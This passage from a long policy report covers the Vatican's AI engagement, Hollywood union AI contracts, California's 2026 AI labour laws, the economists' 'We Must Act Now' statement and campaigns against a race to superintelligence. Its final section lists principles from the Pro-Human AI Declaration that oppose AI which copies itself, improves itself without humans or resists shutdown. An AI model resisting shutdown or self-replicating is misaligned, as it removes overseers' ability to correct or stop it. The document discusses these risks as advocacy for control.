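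Much of the message never reached parishioners. In an AP-NORC poll a month after the encyclical's release, only 40 per cent of American Catholics had heard of it, and fewer than a quarter said they had heard about it at Mass. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021) examined more than 12,000 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan publications between 2014 and 2019, and found that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned climate change. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, Catholics were no more likely than other Americans to call climate change a very serious problem, and Catholic Democrats were far more likely to do so than Catholic Republicans.

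*Laudato Si'* probably drew attention to climate change and may have raised concern for a time, especially among people already inclined to agree, but it did not overcome party loyalty. An encyclical on AI may meet less resistance in the United States, where Pew found in 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about the technology. That could change if one party comes to associate the Pope's position with its opponents. The climate studies also suggest that bishops, teachers and Catholic organisations will need to repeat the message of Leo's letter after the news coverage ends. Czerny's guidelines for local churches could also help with this.

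### Moral cover or a chance to criticise?

Critics of the Vatican's approach worry that companies gain more from these events than the Church does. An executive who appears beside a pope looks trustworthy to customers, regulators and investors, whatever the Pope says. The Rome Call is the clearest example. Microsoft and IBM got to associate themselves publicly with the Vatican in exchange for signing principles that required very little of them, and nobody was in a position to announce violations. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, had similar reasons to value its place at the encyclical's launch.

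Defenders reply that the Church cannot influence people it refuses to meet, and that meeting them has not stopped it from criticising them. The encyclical supports them. It challenges the concentration of power in private firms and says that alignment by a few is not an adequate answer, although Anthropic presents alignment as its speciality. Leo also writes that AI systems do not experience joy or pain, a question Olah left open at the launch. Leo thanked Olah warmly, but in October he argued against legal personality for machines.

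The Vatican listens to campaigners and critics as well as developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-sponsored the October meeting. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*). Another guest, the cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies Gary Marcus, called Leo the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders (Marcus, *Report from the Vatican*, 2026). Campaigners can use the Pope's authority just as companies can, so the Church has to guard its independence from both.

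Leo has not given unconditional approval, so the harshest charge of co-optation fails. But this defence is incomplete, because a company can welcome criticism that does it no harm. The AIDS activists who joined research committees could vote there, and Cambridge could close a laboratory that broke its rules. A company that disappoints the Vatican risks, at most, some embarrassment and not being invited again.

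The Church could ask more of companies without any new powers. Before they appear at its events, it could require specific commitments, such as letting independent evaluators test a model before its release. It could then report each year on which companies had kept their commitments. Some companies would decline, and the Vatican would lose some of the access its defenders value. It would also learn which companies had mainly wanted publicity rather than its advice.

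## Unions and AI: film contracts and state laws, 2023 to 2026

A union can sometimes stop work until companies accept limits on AI, which the Vatican can only request. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike over pay and AI in 2023 and won contracts that restrict how studios use the technology. Most American workers have much less bargaining power, so unions have also asked legislatures for rules. In September 2026 the governor of California signed several into law.

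The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The writers struck for 148 days from 2 May 2023. The actors joined them in July and struck for 118 days.

### What the writers won in 2023

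Before the strike, the guild proposed that AI should not write scripts or serve as source material for them, and that nobody should train AI on its members' work. By the guild's account, the studios rejected this and offered an annual meeting about new technology. The contract that ended the strike went much further. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its main terms:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material".
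- If a company gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from, it cannot count that text against the writer when it sets pay and credit.
- A company cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent.
- The company must tell a writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

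The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year to discuss how they use AI.

The rule on pay and credit probably has the most practical effect. Without it, a studio could generate a screenplay with AI, hire a writer to fix it, and call the job a rewrite, which pays less than an original script. The writer might also have to settle for a smaller credit, and credit affects *residuals*, the payments writers receive when a company reuses a film or programme. Under the contract, the studio must treat the writer as the screenplay's first author, so an AI draft saves it little on the writer's fee.

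The studio can still generate as many drafts as it likes, and the AI clauses do not stop it from hiring fewer writers. Another part of the 2023 contract set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. That probably did more to protect the junior jobs that television writers told Molly Kinder they feared losing.

### What the actors won in 2023

Actors had a different worry, that studios could copy their faces or voices. A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of a performer that appears in scenes the performer never filmed. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) explains the rules for using one. A producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's signed consent, and the session usually counts as paid work.

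The producer also needs consent for most new scenes in the same film, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Payment depends on how many days the actor would have needed to film those scenes in person. If an actor earns $2,000 a day and the scenes would have taken three days, the producer generally owes $6,000. The producer must bargain and get consent separately to use the replica in a different film. Extras have similar rights to refuse.

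These rules remove much of the saving from replacing a working actor with a copy. They help unknown actors less, because a producer can ask for consent in the employment contract itself, and someone who needs the job may be afraid to refuse.

The contract was also weaker on *synthetic performers*, AI-generated characters that look human but do not resemble any identifiable person. Producers only had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". An arbitrator could award money but could not order a producer to remove the character. About 78 per cent of voting members approved the deal, and many opponents thought its AI terms were too weak.

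It is hard to tell how much of this the actors owed to their strike. By 11 October 2023, almost a month before the settlement, the studios had publicly offered to require advance written consent for replicas, and consent and payment for any later use (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). The last month of the strike therefore did not win the basic principle of consent, but the actors had already been on strike for three months when the studios made that offer. The directors' union got some assurances on AI in June 2023 without striking, but it was negotiating while the writers were on strike. The effect of striking is clearer for the writers, because the studios had offered them almost nothing on AI before they walked out.

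### The actors' 2026 contract

Neither union struck when its contract came up for renewal in 2026. The actors' talks ran from 9 February to 2 May, with a break of about six weeks, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creators had presented her as a possible film star in 2025, was an example of what the union feared.

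The new contract lets studios use synthetic performers, under conditions set out in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value in comparison with both a live actor and a digital replica. They must also notify and bargain with the union on a strict schedule. If they break any of these commitments, the union can seek damages greater than the wage an actor would have earned.

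Damages equal to the actor's lost wage would deter very little. Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer would cost $2,000, and the producer has an even chance of losing in arbitration. If damages are $10,000, the synthetic performer costs $7,000 on average (2,000 + ½ × 10,000), which is still less than the actor. If damages are $20,000, the average rises to $12,000 and hiring the actor is cheaper.

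The union had been expected to ask for something simpler, a "Tilly Tax" under which studios would pay the wages they saved by using a synthetic into a fund. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said they would not accept this, because studios were not yet using synthetics and did not want rules for a hypothetical practice. The two sides did not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the comparison with replicas makes the test hard to pass, since a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can. He also expects that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, a long delay for a production with a studio booked.

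His argument is plausible, but it depends on how arbitrators interpret the phrase. A producer might claim that a lower budget is a form of value, and the published summary does not rule this out. Each dispute would also cover only one role, so disputes could become expensive for the union if synthetics became common.

Several less noticed changes closed gaps in the 2023 rules. Studios can now build replicas from ordinary footage, and the new contract gives these the same protection as replicas made by scanning an actor. From July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, which they could previously do without asking. Producers must also pay actors at least the standard day rate when they use a replica that the actor owns.

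The contract also protects strikes, which would lose much of their force if studios could keep filming with replicas of the actors. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if that use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. The clause covers copies of real performers but does not mention synthetic ones, so the union's leverage could still weaken as synthetic performers improve.

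Members approved the deal in June with 91.42 per cent of the votes cast, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports turnout of 19.3 per cent, so fewer than 18 per cent of eligible members voted for the deal. The low turnout may mean that most members were content, or that they paid little attention. The vote also covered pay rises and a plan to merge two pension funds, so it does not measure support for the AI terms alone.

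### Notice of AI training, but no guaranteed payment

The writers' new contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and adds one main rule on AI. A studio must tell the guild when it sells an outside company a licence to train AI on members' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any", in the words of the WGA agreement. The studio must discuss payment but does not have to pay. The actors got a nearly identical clause. The A.V. Club judged in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that the writers' version would make such licences only "slightly more onerous".

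The rule covers only paid licences to unaffiliated companies whose AI systems the public can use. In 2024, the studio Lionsgate let the AI company Runway train a model on its film library for Lionsgate's own use. A similar deal today would probably fall outside the rule, as would training by an AI company that never asked for a licence, the practice writers have complained about most.

The writers may have got little on AI partly because they put their health fund first. The fund was running short of money because the industry had fewer jobs and medical costs were rising. The guild won contributions to it worth at least $321 million over four years, according to the WGA summary of the deal. A union has to weigh AI terms against wages and health insurance, and members who need a doctor this year may reasonably put insurance ahead of a licence for AI training.

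The AI terms have spread to other contracts. The directors' 2026 agreement strengthens their authority over AI-generated footage and requires employers to fund training in new tools, according to Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers (*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*). In October, SAG-AFTRA members ratified new television animation contracts (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026) that expand their AI protections (Lang, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, 2026).

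### A contract tested in arbitration

No public ruling has yet settled what "significant additional value" means, and the clause took effect only in July. The best evidence that unions can enforce AI clauses comes from journalism. Talking Biz News reports that an arbitrator found the news company Politico had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without the notice, bargaining or human oversight that the contract required. One product published live summaries during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other generated reports for paying subscribers.

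The ruling shows that such clauses can bind an employer. But it came more than a year after the convention, too late to stop the summaries from appearing. A film might similarly be finished before an arbitrator decides whether it should have used a synthetic actor.

### California's first attempt

Most workers are easier to replace than film stars, and only about 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Unions have turned to legislation for everyone else. The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). In October 2025 it launched the Workers First Initiative on AI, calling for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, more transparency and better training. It also wanted workers to have a part in AI research and development, but most of the programme dealt with how employers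 use AI.

That same month, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the unions' most prominent state bill. SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionising or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

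Newsom said he shared the concern behind the bill but thought its restrictions were too broad. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* explains that he objected especially to its notice rules, which would have applied even to simple scheduling or workflow software. Employers had made a similar case. A state senator complained in his *Veto Request* (Choi, 2025) that the bill covered low-risk tools and decisions in which a human took part. The state's chamber of commerce welcomed the veto and asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber, 2025).

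### The 2026 laws

The unions returned with a list of nine AI bills, and Newsom signed seven, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The new laws include:

- SB 947, which replaces the vetoed bill. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- SB 951, which requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses.
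- AB 1883, which restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions in health care.
- SB 928, which stops the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists other measures on schools and customer service, including one that gives customers a human representative within 15 minutes if they ask.

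SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 was. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to dismiss someone, a human reviewer must check the decision against other evidence, such as a manager's evaluation or a personnel file. The employer must also give the worker a written notice describing the data used and identifying someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026).

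Much will depend on how "primarily" is interpreted. A manager who approves nearly everything the software recommends could still claim to have made the decision, and a dismissed worker who never receives a notice may have no reason to challenge that claim. SB 947 mostly helps workers after a system has been used against them, whereas the Norwegian data agreements of the 1970s gave workers a say before an employer introduced one.

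Newsom had at least two reasons to sign a version of the bill in 2026 after rejecting it in 2025. The unions had narrowed it to meet his main objection. They had also told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president, which many people expect him to do in 2028. Johnson notes that the signings may improve Newsom's chances. Since the unions sponsored the bills and the chamber of commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951, the same laws probably would not have passed without union pressure. Newsom still vetoed the health care bills, so the unions' threat had a limited effect.

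In 2026, 40 organisations wrote to Congress about AI, but Congress has not passed a comparable law for workers nationwide.

### Objections from employers and economists

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the two main workplace bills over compliance costs and possible penalties. Small firms would find these costs hardest to bear, because they buy their software ready-made and may not know how it produces its recommendations. The unions reply that human oversight is a modest requirement when someone's job is at stake. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. A reviewer who listened to one of her calls could correct a mistake like that in minutes.

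Economists have a broader objection to rules that protect particular jobs. If a studio can make a good film more cheaply with fewer people, viewers may get more films or lower prices, and the money saved can pay for work elsewhere. A rule that prevents the saving helps current union members but hurts customers and people who might have found those other jobs. It can also lead studios to film in other countries. SAG-AFTRA is concerned enough about this to campaign for federal tax incentives for domestic production.

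The unions answer that the people who lose work are seldom the ones who gain it, and some evidence supports them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand American workers reduced the share of people in employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Their estimate is for factory robots, not film software, and it does not show that blocking the robots would have been better than compensating the workers. Most of the Hollywood clauses are easier to defend than a ban because they require a studio to ask actors for permission to copy them and to pay them for the copies. The test for synthetics is closer to the kind of rule economists dislike, since it protects a job even when nobody's likeness has been copied.

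### Comparing contracts and laws

Strikes and legislation both put AI on the agenda and changed the rules. The strikes changed them faster and in more detail, because the people who wrote the clauses knew how studios assign credit and pay for a day's filming. Legislation reaches many more people than the film contracts, which help only those who work under them. For example, a Californian warehouse worker with no union will have the right to a human review from July 2027.

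It is less clear whether the film contracts or the state laws have changed many decisions. The contracts have made replacing an actor more expensive, but nobody has counted the roles they saved, and Hollywood has lost jobs for other reasons. SB 947 has not yet protected anyone from dismissal. Under SB 951, workers learn why they are losing their jobs, but the measure does not prevent the loss.

The unions have renewed the contracts once, keeping their earlier gains and adding to them without a strike. They will have to defend those gains again in 2030, perhaps against studios that can make far better synthetic actors. State laws do not expire as these contracts do, but courts or Congress could override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

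### What neither route covers

These contracts and laws govern how employers use AI but barely affect how it is developed. A studio that complies with them can still buy a more capable model each year, and its unions, like Norwegian shop stewards, have no right to bargain with the company that trains the model.

Several unions signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and SAG-AFTRA's delegates to the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention spoke for a resolution on global AI standards. The writers' guild has also supported copyright cases against AI developers, and in October 2026 it joined two briefs backing the *New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. If courts decided that developers needed permission to train on copyrighted work, the unions' members would gain some influence over those developers. They would probably influence only the price of training, because a developer with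 enough money could buy the licences and keep training.

Unions would be divided over a stronger campaign against building more powerful AI systems. Actors, writers and call centre workers fear that AI will replace them, but electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build the data centres it runs on. In 2025 Google agreed to fund a training organisation run jointly by the electricians' union and employers, with the aim of training 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices. Construction unions also backed a large data centre project near Tucson, Arizona, that year, although the city council voted unanimously against it.

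Much of this work is temporary. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that a data centre site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would need about 1,500 people to build it and about 100 to run it. Building unions can answer that construction workers always move from one project to the next, and that these projects pay well. The AFL-CIO represents both groups, which may help explain why its programme concentrates on AI in the workplace. Everyone in the federation can support human review before a dismissal, but some members would lose their next job if new data centres were halted.

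## The economists' statement on AI, July 2026

A union can bargain over how an employer uses AI, but its contracts can't settle how AI affects jobs and incomes across the economy. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a joint statement on those wider effects called "We Must Act Now". The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

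The statement is 88 words long. Its signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They name large-scale job losses as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI, and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people.

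The signatories do not propose a law, a tax, a spending programme or a deadline, and they do not say who would do the steering. The economists who signed the 2019 carbon statement did propose a tax. The 2026 signatories also do not mention the risk of human extinction, although one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 statement about it.

These omissions helped the organisers attract people who seldom agree. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Paul Krugman from the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and attributes the range of signatories to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. Nearly 2,000 people signed within days.

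The statement was still a change for the profession. American economists had mostly held, like the automation commission of 1966, that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists about AI a month before the statement. Half expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains. The July signatories said publicly that governments should prepare for the possibility of mass unemployment, though they did not predict it.

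AI executives were becoming more optimistic about jobs. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports that Sam Altman said that weekend he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed.

### Acemoglu's small numbers

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, signed although he had published one of the lowest estimates of how much AI would help the economy. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated its effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes by the average saving on those tasks.

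He started with the tasks that AI could in principle affect, which made up about 20 per cent of the economy. He assumed that companies could profitably automate about 23 per cent of these within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the total cost of such tasks by roughly 15 per cent. The gain is therefore about 0.7 per cent (0.046 × 0.15) over a decade. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put it at 0.07 percentage points a year.

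MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. They estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Suppose AI could affect half of all tasks, companies could profitably automate half of those, and costs fell by 30 per cent. The gain over ten years would be 7.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3), more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of much weaker models than companies sell today. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it misses new products and scientific discoveries.

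In May 2026 Acemoglu said his view had not changed much in two years, according to Digital Today. In July he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration in AI's abilities around the turn of the year had surprised him. He accepted that AI could do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years and said the disruption would be "huge". The newsletter summarised this as 10 per cent job displacement, a stronger claim than his, because employers do not always dismiss people whose work a machine could do.

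He remains more cautious than most AI developers. In an essay that month, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, he wrote that he expected AI to be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next decade. He had told Fortune (2026) in June that very large gains from automation would require something close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, and he doubted it was near.

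His emphasis has therefore changed more than his forecast. He now worries more about near-term disruption, but he has argued for over a decade that companies should build technology to help workers instead of replacing them. His essay gives the example of a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle so that a teacher can help them. In October he said that laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

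### Economists who expect much faster growth

Korinek has worked on models with far more dramatic results. If AI can both produce goods and do research, extra output pays for more computers, which generate more ideas, which raise output again, so growth keeps speeding up. In one of his models, productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year, enough to double output per worker in just over four years. Wages collapse in the same model unless the government redistributes income.

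Critics of such models doubt that the loop would run without constraint. Power plants and factories take years to build, regulators may restrict some uses, and work that AI cannot do would hold back everything that depends on it.

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have already begun. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double its ten-year average. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI in the national figures by March 2026. But one year of high growth is weak evidence, because productivity growth often jumps for other reasons.

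The survey by Karger and colleagues shows what other economists thought between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. Each group judged how likely AI was to make slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid case, AI would outperform people at most mental and physical tasks.

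On average the economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and moderate progress 47 per cent. Their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2 per cent. If progress was rapid, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent, and AI to cause about half of the fall, or 10 million lost jobs.

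Growth of 3.5 per cent is close to the US rate in the 1990s, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic partners. The typical economist in the survey therefore did not expect a change larger than the Industrial Revolution, even if AI came to surpass people at most tasks. But the economists were very unsure, and in the rapid case they saw an 80 per cent chance that growth would fall between 1 and 7 per cent.

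The researchers also tested why experts disagreed. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. The survey results suggested instead that the main disagreement was over what very capable AI would do to the economy, so better tests of AI models would not settle the argument. Many of the answers may also be out of date, because the economists gave them in the same months that Acemoglu noticed the acceleration.

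### Young workers and the payroll data

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by "AI exposure", meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could affect, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

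Total employment at these firms grew, even in the most exposed jobs. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Relative to their starting levels, employment in the more exposed group ended 19 per cent below that in the other (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

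Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. This fits the television writers' fear that studios would stop hiring beginners. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it to help with their own work.

The 2025 versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and then 16 per cent, from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The August 2026 revision uses the simpler comparison, by which the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in about a year, not six. The researchers acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the adjusted estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the model after they improved their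 data.

They say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Other studies give less reason to blame AI. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) covers all private-sector jobs in Norway and finds almost no difference by exposure to AI. Danish researchers found a decline among young workers similar to the American one, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, links exposure to job declines only for the young. The payroll study is good evidence that young Americans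 in exposed jobs are falling behind, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

Economists disagree even about which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure shortly before the statement. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the results. Two of the measures track what people do with Anthropic's and Microsoft's AI systems. The others rely on experts' judgements, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and job advertisements that mention AI skills. The results differ most for jobs that people often call doomed, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results with several measures, which partly addresses Slok's concern for their own study. But a government deciding which workers to retrain would still get a different list depending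 on the measure it used.

### How independent were the signatories?

Korinek was on leave from his university to head Anthropic's Transformative AI Economic Studies, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), mentioned his leave. The signatories included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jeff Dean of Google, Sarah Friar of OpenAI, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI. Brynjolfsson had co-founded Workhelix, which advises companies on AI.

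Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public, stood to gain when famous economists said their products might matter more than the steam engine. They gave up nothing by agreeing that someone should build guardrails. But company staff did not control the text. Acemoglu, who calls the pursuit of AGI an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work, refused to sign the first version and helped revise it.

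Economists also depend on the companies for evidence. To separate automation from assistance, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. No outsider could produce those records without the company's help, whereas the volunteers in St. Louis could collect baby teeth without asking the Atomic Energy Commission.

### "We must do something"

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) called the text "completely vague and unspecific". He feared that the organisers would later publish detailed proposals and that the public would assume everyone who had signed the statement supported them. DeLong (2026), an economist who republished the post, agreed that people who insist on action first often have a particular action in mind. Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed the statement but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it gave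 governments no principle to follow.

Others thought the statement already went too far. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had steered the development of the steam engine. McAfee (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, rewrote the text to ask for the ability to respond quickly to problems, because nobody yet knows what they will be. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* warns that politicians will hear only the urgency, and cites the European Union's privacy law, which was meant to protect consumers but increased market concentration.

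When the organisers released the statement, they gave uncertainty as a reason to act. "We are driving in the fog," said Cunningham, who wanted a coordinated effort to see more clearly. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but might have a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not help anyone decide which preparations to make.

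Smith's most serious objection is that nobody can steer AI towards helping workers, because inventors do not know how businesses will use an invention. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would replace human radiologists, but demand for them rose. Smith adds that many later studies contradict Acemoglu's finding that robots reduced employment.

Acemoglu's essay partly answers him. It proposes taxing labour and capital at the same rate, so that a company would no longer save tax by replacing a worker with a machine. A government could do that without predicting how any invention will turn out. Smith's objection applies more to Acemoglu's proposal to subsidise demonstration projects, since officials would have to choose the projects. The statement includes none of these measures, and many signatories might reject them.

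### What has happened since July

Little connects the statement to any new law or government programme. House Democrats held a session on AI and jobs the next day, but they had already scheduled it. Many senior Democrats preferred to leave legislation to the next Congress. California's September law on AI and mass layoffs came from the unions. Central bank research also predated the statement. The Dallas study and the survey by Karger, who works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, appeared months earlier.

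Researchers and private funders have done more. Brynjolfsson's group now plans to update its payroll figures every month. In October *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI, and in November the Laude Institute announced $40 million for four laboratories. Some of this work would have gone ahead without the statement, since the payroll study began a year before it.

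The new research responds to the signatories' call to understand AI's effects, which economists can study without anyone's permission. To build institutions, economists would have to agree on a policy and persuade a government to adopt it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported retraining for workers who lose jobs to automation, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance of becoming policy. Only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public.

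## The joint campaign against a race to superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the campaign group that later co-sponsored the Vatican's October meeting, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, or smarter-than-human AI, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and strong public support for building them. The economists who signed "We Must Act Now" nine months later were a different coalition and did not ask anyone to stop building more powerful AI.

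More than 800 prominent people had signed the statement on the day of its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) soon counted 50,000 signatures. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

FLI had made a similar appeal in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No major laboratory did. The 2025 statement had a narrower target and no time limit. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told The Decoder that it proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". People Matters reported that Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, first wanted the statement to give people "social permission" to talk about the subject. He hoped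 for international cooperation later, perhaps modelled on nuclear treaties.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, according to Attack of the Fanboy, a website summarising a report in The Verge. They included progressive organisers, religious leaders, union representatives and supporters of President Trump, and they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They ratified a text that members of the coalition had drafted in earlier workshops, and FLI released it on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles. The main ones on powerful AI are:

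- Nobody should develop superintelligence until the two conditions in the 2025 statement hold.
- Powerful systems must have an off switch that works promptly.
- Developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Where it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body must review it before development starts and have the power to prohibit it.

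Other principles deal with AI that people already use. They would require bots to be labeled as bots, bar companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. They would also deny AI legal personhood, as Pope Leo did in October.

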